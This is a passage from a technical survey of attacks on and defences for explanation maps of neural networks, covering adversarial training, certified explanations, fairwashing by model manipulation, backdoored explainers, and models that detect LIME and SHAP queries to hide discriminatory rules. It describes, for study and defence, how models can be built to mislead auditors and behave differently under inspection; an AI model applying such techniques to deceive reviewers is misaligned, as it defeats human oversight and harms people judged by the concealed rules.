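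One backward pass gives the gradient. A second pass, through the dot product of $v$ and the gradient, gives $Hv$ without computing $H$. The squared norm of $Hv$ is then an estimate of the squared Frobenius norm of $H$. For example, the matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ has a squared Frobenius norm of 25. The vector $(1, 1)$ gives an estimate of 45 and $(1, -1)$ gives 5, and their average is 25. A single vector gives a rough estimate, but the errors average out over many training images.

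Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, takes less compute. Developers often use it anyway to make networks perform better on new data. The bound on the Hessian contains products of the weight norms of all layers, so shrinking the weights lowers it quickly. In a six-layer network, halving every layer's norm makes each term of the bound 128 to 4,096 times smaller. The weights cannot shrink indefinitely, because the network still has to separate the classes.

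The third method is to train with softplus from the start, which reduced the Hessian norm nearly in proportion to $\beta$ in the experiment described earlier. Dombrowski and colleagues report that each method made maps more robust on CIFAR-10 and that combining them helped most. However, their main test used random Gaussian noise, which is much weaker than an attack. The Hessian penalty also applies only at the training images, so it does not directly limit the curvature at the points an attacker might reach.

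### Putting the explanation into the training loss

Chen and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR). They attack each training image $x$ to produce $\tilde{x}$, and train on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAR}} = \mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{IG}(x, \tilde{x})\|_1.$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. The second uses Integrated Gradients to divide the change in training loss from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ among the pixels, then adds up the absolute values of their contributions. If one pixel contributes 5, another −5, and the rest 0, the loss does not change, but the penalty is 10.

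Noppel adapts RAR to other explanation methods by penalising the distance between the maps of $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ in the network being trained. A network that returns the same map for every image would bring this penalty to zero. To avoid rewarding such networks, Noppel proposes a loss that refers back to the original network, with parameters $\hat{\theta}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{X-PGD-AT}} = \mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\, D\big(h_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, h_{\hat{\theta}}(x)\big).$$

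The map of the attacked image now has to match the map that the original network gave for the clean image.

This loss extends PGD-AT, a standard form of adversarial training in which the developer repeatedly attacks the current network and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels. Noppel extends two variants, TRADES and MART, in a similar way. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against the change in the network's predictions under attack, and MART gives extra weight to images that the network tends to get wrong. The original methods protect only predictions, not explanations. The extended versions are called X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART.

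### Noppel's comparison of nine defences

Noppel tested these six methods, RAR, and two others that are designed to protect explanations but don't train on worst-case attacks. Adversarial Training on Explanations (ATEX) trains on points moved at right angles to the gradient. The Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC) penalises differences between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly altered copy.

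The network was ResNet20, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker tried to make its Grad-CAM explanation map show a square, and could change each colour value in the image by at most 8/255 of the full range. Each attack ran for 500 steps, with settings tuned separately for every defended network. Seven people judged whether sample maps looked close enough to the square. Based on their votes, Noppel counts a map as fooled if its mean squared error from the square is below 0.084.

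The table gives results for attacks that change the map but keep the label. X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART and RAR trained on this kind of attack. The clean-map column gives the mean squared error between the defended and original networks' maps on unaltered images.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate | Change in clean maps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0 | – |
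| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.044 | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.036 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.047 | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.099 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.045 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.095 | 606 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.093 | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.050 | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.108 | 120 |

Ordinary adversarial training reduced the fooling rate to practically zero without using explanations, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 to 17 percentage points. Most of the methods built for explanations failed. The versions that attack explanations during training took about six times as long as their ordinary counterparts. Most of that time was spent generating the attacks, which need more steps to change the explanation map as well.

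X-TRADES is the exception. It stopped the attack as well as ordinary adversarial training did and lost only 3.8 points of accuracy. Even with that loss, it looks like the best choice in the table for a developer concerned only about attacks on the map. But it barely protects the labels. When the attacker tried to change both the label and the map, the network classified only 3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 31.5% for TRADES, although its map still did not show the square. Noppel concludes that ordinary adversarial training is the better defence overall and that the explanation-aware versions currently add little or nothing.

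A further experiment suggests why some of the methods failed. Noppel also trained X-PGD-AT and RAR on attacks that changed both the label and the map. The resulting networks resisted attacks that keep the label, with fooling rates of 2% or less. Training on attacks against the label worked whether or not the loss included the explanation, while including the explanation did not prevent failure on its own. Noppel says the reason is still unknown. Adversarial training has been found to flatten decision boundaries, which may explain the result, but Noppel did not measure curvature.

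The choice of target seems to matter less. Networks trained against maps that highlight the left half of the image also resisted attacks targeting the right half, and vice versa.

It is too early to generalise from this comparison to other explanation methods, because Grad-CAM produces coarse maps and attacks on Gradient or LRP may behave differently. The test was also not ideal for ATEX and CRC, which were designed for gradient-based maps. For ATEX, Noppel had to use settings published for another network. The explanation-aware methods were tuned in only 30 to 60 trials of three epochs each, so better versions of X-PGD-AT or X-MART may exist.

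The measure of change in clean maps also needs careful interpretation. It reveals when a network's maps have become uninformative, a failure that earlier studies had not tested for. But it also penalizes a network whose maps faithfully show that it now uses different features. Adversarial training can cause such a shift, and the maps should then change.

### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that works against today's attacks may fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that, for a given input, no change below a stated size can alter a stated property of the explanation map.

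The simplest certificate uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The Gradient map cannot change until the input crosses a kink, so the certified radius is the distance to the nearest kink. In the earlier example of a ReLU network with two inputs and an output of 0.01, the certified radius at the midpoint between the two kinks is 0.005. This certificate guarantees that the map stays identical, but it applies only to Gradient and often covers only tiny changes to the input.

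Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, instead start with the range of values an attacker could give each input and calculate the resulting range for every unit, then for every entry of the gradient. For the small shift in $x_1$ considered earlier in the two-input softplus network, the guaranteed range of the first gradient entry is usefully narrow with $\beta = 1$, but with $\beta = 1000$ it spans nearly all of 0 to 1. In deep networks the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the team trains networks to keep them narrow. The method can also cover small changes to the network's parameters.

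Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it also works for large networks. Like SmoothGrad, it adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, but it then takes a vote on the results to obtain a provable guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the first tight guarantee of this kind for predictions. In the same year, Levine, Singla and Feizi used smoothing to certify how many of the $k$ most relevant features two explanation maps share.

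*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* certifies each pixel separately, for any explanation method. The procedure marks the pixels in the top $K$ percent of a map as important and the rest as unimportant. It repeats this for many noisy copies of the image and counts how often each pixel gets the same mark. If the share of copies that agree exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the pixel receives a certificate with radius

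$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise, the method abstains. The formula follows from a limit on how fast the vote can shift. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies agrees at the original image, then after a change of length $s$ the share is still at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right).$$

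Below the radius, this share stays above one half, so the majority cannot change. Since the procedure estimates the shares from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

The certified changes are small. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the noise level in the earlier SmoothGrad calculation, thresholds of 75%, 90% and 99% give radii of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.35. The 2019 attack changed ImageNet photographs by a distance of up to about 12. Certifying that distance with a threshold of 99% would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would completely obscure the picture.

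For comparison, a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, each value can change by less than one step. Certificates of this size can cover changes to a few pixels, but not the faint changes across the whole image that the Berlin attack makes.

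A pixel certificate also applies only to the vote. The ordinary map of the same image may still change, and the certificate does not cover the sign or exact size of a pixel's relevance. The certificate holds even if the label changes, so an attacker who flips the label with a change below the radius can count on the certified pixels keeping their marks, which helps hide the attack.

A map that ignores the image would have every pixel certified, so *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* reports the share of certified pixels along with two tests of whether they are meaningful. One arranges images of different classes in a grid and checks whether the certified pixels lie in the image being explained. The other removes the pixels certified as important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Among 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, LRP and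 RISE offered the best balance. RISE is a black-box method that hides random parts of the image.

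## Changing the model so that its explanations mislead

Robust training and certificates protect explanations against changes to the input, but they don't help when the person who supplies the network wants its maps to mislead. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who finds that an income-prediction model relies on race and sex. Instead of removing the bias, the developer retrains the model until its maps no longer show it. A regulator can test the model's accuracy but doesn't have the original network to compare maps with. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair model look fair through its explanations.

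### Retraining a network to give false maps

Heo and colleagues start from a trained network with parameters $w_0$ and continue training it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w, w_0),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\mathcal{L}_F$ penalises maps that differ from what the manipulator wants. One version of the penalty pulls every map towards a fixed region, such as the border of the picture. Two others target the top pixels and the map's centre of mass, as Ghorbani's attacks on inputs had done. The manipulator changes the parameters once, and the false maps then appear for new images that nobody has altered.

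The team tested this on three ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the share of 10,000 validation images whose maps passed a success threshold that the team chose empirically. The numbers in brackets are the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The LRP maps come from a late layer, where they were easier to manipulate than at the pixel level.

| Manipulation | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
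|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed region | Grad-CAM | 89.2% (0.9) | 97.3% (1.9) | 81.8% (0.7) |
| Fixed region | LRP | 87.5% (0.6) | 83.2% (3.1) | 26.6% (1.9) |
| Top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0% (0.3) | 99.9% (1.4) | 98.3% (1.3) |
| Top pixels | LRP | 96.3% (0.8) | 61.5% (2.4) | 53.8% (2.1) |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% (1.8) | 67.3% (1.4) | 72.7% (2.0) |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9% (2.0) | 63.3% (2.7) | 51.9% (1.6) |

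A regulator who had never seen the original network would hardly notice losses of this size. A more ambitious version swapped two classes' maps with each other, so that the explanation for "African elephant" highlighted a fire truck in the same composite picture. With LRP, the swap worked on about 95% of 200 test pictures for VGG19 and about a third for ResNet50. It almost never worked for DenseNet121 with either method.

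Retraining might also have changed which parts of an image the network uses, in which case the new maps could be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this on one manipulated DenseNet121 by deleting parts of each image in the order of relevance given by a map. The original and manipulated networks lost confidence at nearly the same rate when the order came from the original maps. When it came from the false maps, both lost less confidence than when the order was random. The manipulated network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image as before.

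Adding random noise to the parameters neither revealed nor undid the manipulation in the case tested. Adversarial training did not prevent it either, since the manipulator can continue that training while falsifying the maps. SmoothGrad maps were harder to falsify. Making them convincingly false lowered VGG19's top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's top five predictions, by around 10%. However, the retraining targeted plain Gradient maps, so this was not an adaptive attack on SmoothGrad.

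### The directions that training leaves free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explained why such manipulation is possible. The paper comes from the same Berlin group as the 2019 attack on inputs. The group aimed for more than Heo's team did, wanting the manipulated network to keep its outputs as well as its accuracy and to produce maps that match a target explanation.

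The argument assumes that realistic images lie on a data manifold, a smooth surface of low dimension within the space of all possible images. This is plausible for handwritten digits because almost any list of 784 brightness values looks like static, and digits vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant and thickness. Let $D$ now stand for the number of input features, and $d$ for the dimension of this surface $S$. At each point of $S$, $d$ independent directions run along the surface and span the tangent space. The other $D - d$ directions are perpendicular to it and lead to unrealistic inputs.

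Training constrains the network's outputs only on the data, which lie on $S$. This determines how the score changes along $S$, but not in the directions perpendicular to it. Gradient-based maps depend on both, so if $d$ is much smaller than $D$, a manipulator can choose most of what the map shows.

Theorem 2 of the paper makes this precise. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface $S$, which is closed and does not cross itself, and that the derivatives of the classifier's score $g$ are bounded. Then for any target explanation $h^t$ there is another classifier $\tilde{g}$ such that

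$$\tilde{g}(x) = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MSE}\left(h_{\tilde{g}}(x),\, h^t(x)\right) \le \frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

Both classifiers have the same training, validation and test error. Anders and colleagues prove this for Gradient, Gradient × Input and a simple form of LRP.

The proof for Gradient constructs $\tilde{g}$. Near any point of $S$, choose coordinates of which the first $d$ run along the surface and the rest are zero on it. Then define

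$$\tilde{g}(x) = g(x_1, \dots, x_d, 0, \dots, 0) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h_i^t\, x_i.$$

On $S$ the sum is zero, so the two scores agree. But the derivative of $\tilde{g}$ in each perpendicular direction $i$ is the target value $h_i^t$, which may vary along the surface. To cover all of $S$, the proof blends many of these local pieces using smooth weights that sum to one. Every piece has the same value on $S$, so the blending does not change the gradient there.

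After rescaling, all entries of both maps lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the squared error is at most 1 in each of the $d$ directions along the surface. It is 0 in the other directions, so the average squared error is at most $d/D$.

This bound uses coordinates aligned with the surface $S$, but pixel coordinates are not aligned with it. More generally, a manipulator cannot change the part of the gradient that lies along $S$, but can make the perpendicular part so large that it dominates the map. The manipulator therefore cannot produce a target explanation that lies mostly along $S$. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that a given network can be trained to compute it.

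### A loan model that appears to ignore gender

Anders and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bank that scores applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women), income (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and taxes paid. The weights are $w = (0.9, 0.1, 0)$, so the model discriminates heavily against women. Everyone pays 40% tax, so every applicant satisfies

$$0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}} = 0.$$

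The bank can add any multiple of the left side to the score without changing a decision. Adding it 1,000 times changes the weights to

$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000\,(0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000).$$

The table shows this calculation for two applicants, each with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2. A positive score means the bank grants the loan.

| | Original model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
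| Gradient map | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 400.1, −1000) |
| Gender's share of total absolute relevance | 90% | 0.06% |
| Score of the man | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Score of the woman | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Gradient × Input map for the woman | (−0.9, 0.05, 0) | (−0.9, 200.05, −200) |
| Score of the woman if her taxes are entered as 0.199 | −0.85 | 0.15 |

The manipulated model still rejects the woman and accepts the man, but its explanation now highlights financial features. A careful reader of the Gradient × Input map could detect the manipulation by adding the relevance scores of income and taxes, which nearly cancel and leave 0.05. This would be much harder with hundreds of related features.

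The bank also has less freedom than the phrase "arbitrarily manipulated" in the paper's abstract suggests. It can choose only the multiple it adds. To make gender look unimportant, it has to give income and taxes large weights of opposite sign, in a ratio of about 2 to 5, so it cannot produce a map in which gender hardly counts and both income and taxes count in the applicant's favour. With $d = 2$ and $D = 3$, the theorem's bound of 2/3 is a weak guarantee anyway.

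The last row of the table shows a drawback of the manipulation. An error of half a percent in the tax entry turns the manipulated model's rejection into an approval, because the applicant no longer lies exactly on the surface. The original model ignores taxes, so the error would not change its decision.

### Making every map show the number 42

Curved surfaces and deep networks do not allow such a direct construction. Anders and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the original network with the loss

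$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left\|g(x_i) - \tilde{g}(x_i)\right\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \left\|h_{\tilde{g}}(x_i) - h^t\right\|^2$$

over the training images $x_i$, with $\gamma = 4$. The target explanation was a picture of the number 42, the same for every image. They used three datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The explanation methods were Gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP.

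The manipulated networks showed the 42 on test images as well. The structural similarity between their maps and the target was about 0.8, and the mean squared error between the old and new class probabilities was of the order of 0.001. The paper puts the change in accuracy at about 0.2 percent. Its detailed results agree for the two simpler datasets but are somewhat worse for CIFAR-10:

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
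|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% | 94.72% | 92.47% |
| Manipulated for Gradient | 98.84% | 94.58% | 91.77% |
| Manipulated for Gradient × Input | 98.96% | 94.48% | 91.53% |
| Manipulated for Integrated Gradients | 98.95% | 94.65% | 91.62% |
| Manipulated for LRP | 98.95% | 94.68% | 92.08% |

A drop of up to 0.9 points is still small, and smaller than most of the drops in Heo's experiments, though those used much larger images and 1,000 classes. A map showing 42 for every picture would deceive nobody, so a bank that wanted to fairwash its model would need maps that look plausible and vary between applicants. The theorem and the loss function both allow for this, but the experiments did not test it. The experiments also left out the sign of relevance, as the group's earlier attack on inputs had done.

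### Projecting the map onto the manifold

The same geometry suggests a defence. If two classifiers agree everywhere on $S$, a small step along $S$ changes both scores by the same amount, so their gradients have the same component along the surface. Anders and colleagues keep only this component:

$$\hat{h}_g(x) = P\,h_g(x),$$

where $P$ projects onto the tangent space at $x$. In the loan example, projection removes everything in the direction $(0, 0.4, -1)$. Both models then give about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$, and gender is again by far the most important feature.

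For images, $P$ must be estimated from data. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the team took each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. CIFAR-10 images have no neighbours close enough for this, so for each class the team trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. They then estimated the tangent space from the directions in which an image changes most as its code changes. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Current hardware would be faster, but the team describes the task as computationally demanding and challenging for datasets like ImageNet.

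Projection largely restored the maps of the manipulated image classifiers, which again looked similar to the projected maps of the original networks. The team then tried an adaptive attack, training networks to show the 42 in the projected maps. These maps resembled the target far less than the unprojected maps had in the ordinary attack. On FashionMNIST, this remained true when the team raised $\gamma$ from 4 to 9 to put more weight on the explanation.

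This is good evidence, but not a guarantee. The argument for projection requires the two classifiers to agree exactly on the whole surface, but a reviewer can only check that they nearly agree on a finite sample. Adding a ripple of $0.001\sin(1000t)$ along some direction $t$ changes the score by at most 0.001 but the slope by up to 1. An attacker who could train such fine ripples into a network could alter the projected map too. The experiments suggest this is hard with ordinary fine-tuning.

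### Whether real data lie on a manifold

Measurements roughly support the assumption for images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates the dimension of seven popular datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and finds that each is far below the number of pixels. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites estimates between 7 and 13 for MNIST, as well as a network that accurately reconstructed the digit images from only five numbers each.

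The exact value depends heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. With 784 pixels, $d/D$ is 0.01 for a dimension of 8 and 0.11 for 85. Either value leaves most dimensions available to the attack. The defence is more sensitive to the estimate, because projecting onto too few dimensions deletes real information and projecting onto too many lets part of the manipulation through.

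The attack also depends less than the defence on the assumption that the data has low-dimensional structure. Any finite set of test images is itself a manifold of dimension zero, so Theorem 2 implies that some classifier agrees with the original on every test image and has exactly the target explanation at each of them. A manipulator who only has to pass a test on a fixed dataset therefore doesn't need the data to have any low-dimensional structure. That structure matters for new inputs and for the defence, which needs a tangent space to project onto.

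The defence also requires that the surface not bend too sharply. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that a smooth two-dimensional surface can reproduce the distances within any finite dataset almost perfectly if nothing limits its shape. Smoothness and low dimension alone therefore place almost no constraint on the data. Even smoothness is doubtful for language, which Anders and colleagues had named as a promising area for their methods. Language models represent each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, and the statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject a smooth, regular structure for these lists.

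### Who supplies the data

The projection depends on the dataset, not the model, so Noppel expects it, in principle, to work against direct manipulation of the model. This helps only if the reviewer can get suitable data from someone other than the manipulator. Heo and colleagues point out that the owner of a system typically does not disclose its training data.

An owner who chooses the data can use the defence for fairwashing. Suppose the bank gives the reviewer a sample of only women. Gender never varies in this sample, so the gender direction is perpendicular to the data and the projection removes it. The map of the original, openly discriminatory model becomes $(0, 0.086, 0.034)$, so the reviewer sees no sign of discrimination even though the bank has not changed the model.

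This problem arises even with unmanipulated data. Gender takes only the values −1 and 1 in the example, so the applicants lie on two separate lines and not on a plane. Along each line, income and taxes rise together while gender stays fixed. The projection keeps gender in the paper's calculation because the calculation treats the data as a plane, which includes applicants halfway between the two values. Many sensitive attributes in tabular data are such categories. A better test for them is to change the attribute and query the model again, which in the example would reveal a difference of 1.8 between the scores of otherwise identical men and women.

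### Whether the manipulated map is false

The two loan models are different functions. If taxes rise by 0.001 and income stays the same, the manipulated model's score falls by 1, and its Gradient map correctly shows this. One can therefore argue that the map is faithful and that the bank has changed the model rather than falsified its explanation.

Whether this defence succeeds depends on what the reader wants to know. A regulator wants to know how the bank treats real applicants, and for them the decision depends almost entirely on gender. The map would mislead the regulator, because it mostly describes applicants who cannot exist. But for an engineer worried about data-entry errors or deliberately altered inputs, the sensitivity to taxes is a serious fault, and projection would hide it.

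Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, side with the regulator. They propose that a map can be a meaningful explanation only if it lies along the data manifold. To measure this, they divide the length of the map's component along the manifold by the map's full length. Treating the data as a plane gives a ratio of 0.999 for the original loan model and 0.0008 for the manipulated one. They also tested networks on artificial digits generated from ten underlying numbers, whose manifold they knew exactly. Gradient's ratio averaged 0.31, compared with about 0.1 for a random map, and adversarial training raised the average to 0.68.

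A ratio of 0.31 means only about a tenth of the map's squared length lies along the manifold. Most of a Gradient map thus describes directions that training does not constrain, even when nobody has manipulated the network. Bordt and colleagues found that the ratio rises early in training, then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. They also prove that an idealised network can classify without error while its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold for almost half of the inputs. These results weaken the contrast between unmanipulated and manipulated maps, because the manipulator takes control of a part of the map that was never reliable evidence about the network's behaviour on real data.

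A map can lie along the manifold and still be incorrect. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a method that returns a random direction from the tangent space, producing maps that look structured but have nothing to do with the model. In their user study, people preferred maps with a larger share in the tangent space, so such maps may be more persuasive without being more faithful.

The same freedom casts doubt on some developers' practice of adding a penalty to the training loss so that maps highlight the regions that human experts consider relevant. Noppel observes that this closely resembles model manipulation and may falsify the maps by accident. A network could satisfy the penalty by changing its gradient in perpendicular directions while still relying on the image's background.

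### A manipulation that no prediction can reveal

Many classifiers allow a simpler manipulation that does not depend on the manifold at all. They convert their scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into class probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},$$

and explanation methods usually work on the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $t(x)$ to every score leaves all probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{t(x)}$ cancels. The gradient of each score, however, changes by the gradient of $t$. With two classes and scores of $x_1$ and $-x_1$, adding $100\,x_2$ to both changes the Gradient map for the first class from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 100)$, though $x_2$ has no influence on any prediction.

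Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19 without retraining it. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. In their examples, Grad-CAM then highlighted the top left corner of the picture, whether it was explaining a football, a maze or a dog.

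The map here is false in a stronger sense than in the loan example. The two networks give the same probabilities for every possible input, realistic or not, so the new map cannot correctly describe any behaviour. The remedy is also simpler, which is to compute maps from the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas found that these maps did not change at all. Differences between two class scores are equally safe, since $t$ cancels in them. For tests that delete pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret similarly recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the score. These measures do not protect against the Berlin manipulation, which changes the probabilities themselves on inputs away from the data. The same freedom to change the model on such inputs exposes LIME and SHAP to attack, because they query the model on unrealistic inputs.

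### Later attacks and the search for a way to detect them

The networks manipulated by Heo's and Anders's teams show false maps for every input, so a reviewer has many chances to notice. The networks in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) give normal maps until a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The attacker can then make the network show a chosen map, with or without changing the prediction, or change the prediction and leave the map unchanged. In one case study, the trigger made an Android malware detector classify malware as harmless and highlight harmless features of the app, which testing on files without the trigger would not reveal.

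Other researchers have extended model manipulation to tabular data, where fairwashing matters most. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists a 2020 attack by Dimanov and colleagues on networks trained on credit and criminal-justice records. The attack affected SHAP as well as gradient-based methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes resistance to model manipulation among its metrics. The tester deliberately changes the model's parameters, limits how much the predictions may change, and measures how much the explanation maps change. This shows how vulnerable an explanation method is, but not whether someone has already manipulated a particular network.

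As of April 2026, Noppel had found no thorough study of how to detect models changed so that their explanations mislead. Many techniques exist for finding networks with manipulated predictions, such as looking for unusual parameters or activations. Noppel expects similar techniques to work for manipulated explanations, but nobody has shown this yet. Noppel knows of only one method for repairing networks with manipulated explanations, which replaces the layers that normalise activations after the user has received the model. This method changes the network's architecture, and how well it works against an attacker who expects it is unknown.

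## Explanation methods that query the model on unrealistic inputs

LIME and SHAP use no gradients, but they query the model on artificial variants of the input. Their explanations therefore depend on the model's behaviour away from the data manifold, as did the maps that Anders and colleagues falsified. In the earlier bank example, every applicant pays 40% tax. To explain the decision about an applicant with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, SHAP might replace the income with another applicant's 0.9 and leave the taxes at 0.2, a combination that no real applicant has. LIME's usual version for tables adds random noise to each feature separately, so almost every variant breaks the tax rule.

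Sarpong and Commey regard a model's output on unrealistic inputs as extrapolation, because the training data contain nothing like them. This is a problem even when the developer is honest, and a dishonest developer can exploit it by building a model that detects artificial inputs and treats them differently. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this to the diesel scandal, in which some cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

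### Hiding a discriminatory rule

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but follow a harmless rule on inputs that look artificial. Such a model makes discriminatory decisions about real applicants, but LIME and SHAP mostly query it on artificial-looking inputs, where it follows the harmless rule.

The team used three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Florida and their estimated risk of reoffending, Communities and Crime covers 1,994 places in the United States, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. In each dataset, the discriminatory rule used only one sensitive feature, while the harmless rule used decoys. The decoys were one or two random features that the team added to the first two datasets, and the loan rate as a percentage of income in German Credit.

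The table gives results for the 10% of each dataset held out for testing. The sensitive feature counts as hidden if another feature has the highest relevance. Values in brackets are for two decoys. Agreement is the share of real cases in which the model's decision matched the discriminatory rule's.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Agreement, model built against LIME | Agreement, model built against SHAP |
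|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% (67%) | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% (71%) | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The paper's introduction states that neither method flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case. The actual results are weaker, especially for SHAP. With one decoy, SHAP still ranked race first for 16% of the COMPAS test cases, or about 100 defendants. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that even a few such cases would alert an inspector. The attack on LIME leaves hardly any such cases.

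SHAP is harder to fool partly because its variants keep some of the original values and so look more realistic. When Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, their models distinguished real inputs from artificial ones with 99% accuracy for LIME's variants but only 71% to 85% for SHAP's. When a model misclassifies a real person as an artificial input, it applies the harmless rule to that person, so agreement falls below 100%. The size of this drop is uncertain, since Carmichael and Scheirer measured 97% to 99% agreement on Communities and Crime, compared with 75% in the original attack.

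The other reason is that SHAP's relevances have a fixed sum for each prediction. Suppose that sum is 0.60 and race keeps a relevance of 0.22 because the deception is imperfect. A single decoy gets the remaining 0.38 and outranks race, but two decoys that split it equally get 0.19 each, so race ranks first.

Slack and colleagues also varied how accurately the model recognised artificial inputs. LIME kept identifying race until the model recognised these inputs quite accurately, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at lower accuracy, but more gradually. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiments with nearly identical results.

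A reviewer gains little by changing the settings of either method. The attack on LIME worked equally well with different neighbourhood sizes, and the attack on SHAP worked with different numbers of reference points. Using both methods helps more, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

Chauhan and colleagues therefore multiply each feature's LIME relevance by its SHAP relevance. In their tests, they could reliably identify the sensitive feature from the product under a wider range of attacks than from either method alone. They acknowledge as a limitation that these attacks were built for LIME or SHAP, not for the combination. Multiplication also hides the sensitive feature if an attack reduces either relevance to 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the other method returns. In an example from Slack's team, the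 attack reduced LIME's relevance for race from −0.42 to exactly 0.

### Sampling only realistic variants

If artificial variants looked like real data, a model could not treat them differently without also changing its decisions about real people. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) proposed an early defence based on this idea. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested the idea more broadly, using three kinds of generator that learn patterns in the training data and produce new examples from them. They gave the attacker the same generators, so the attack was adaptive to that extent.

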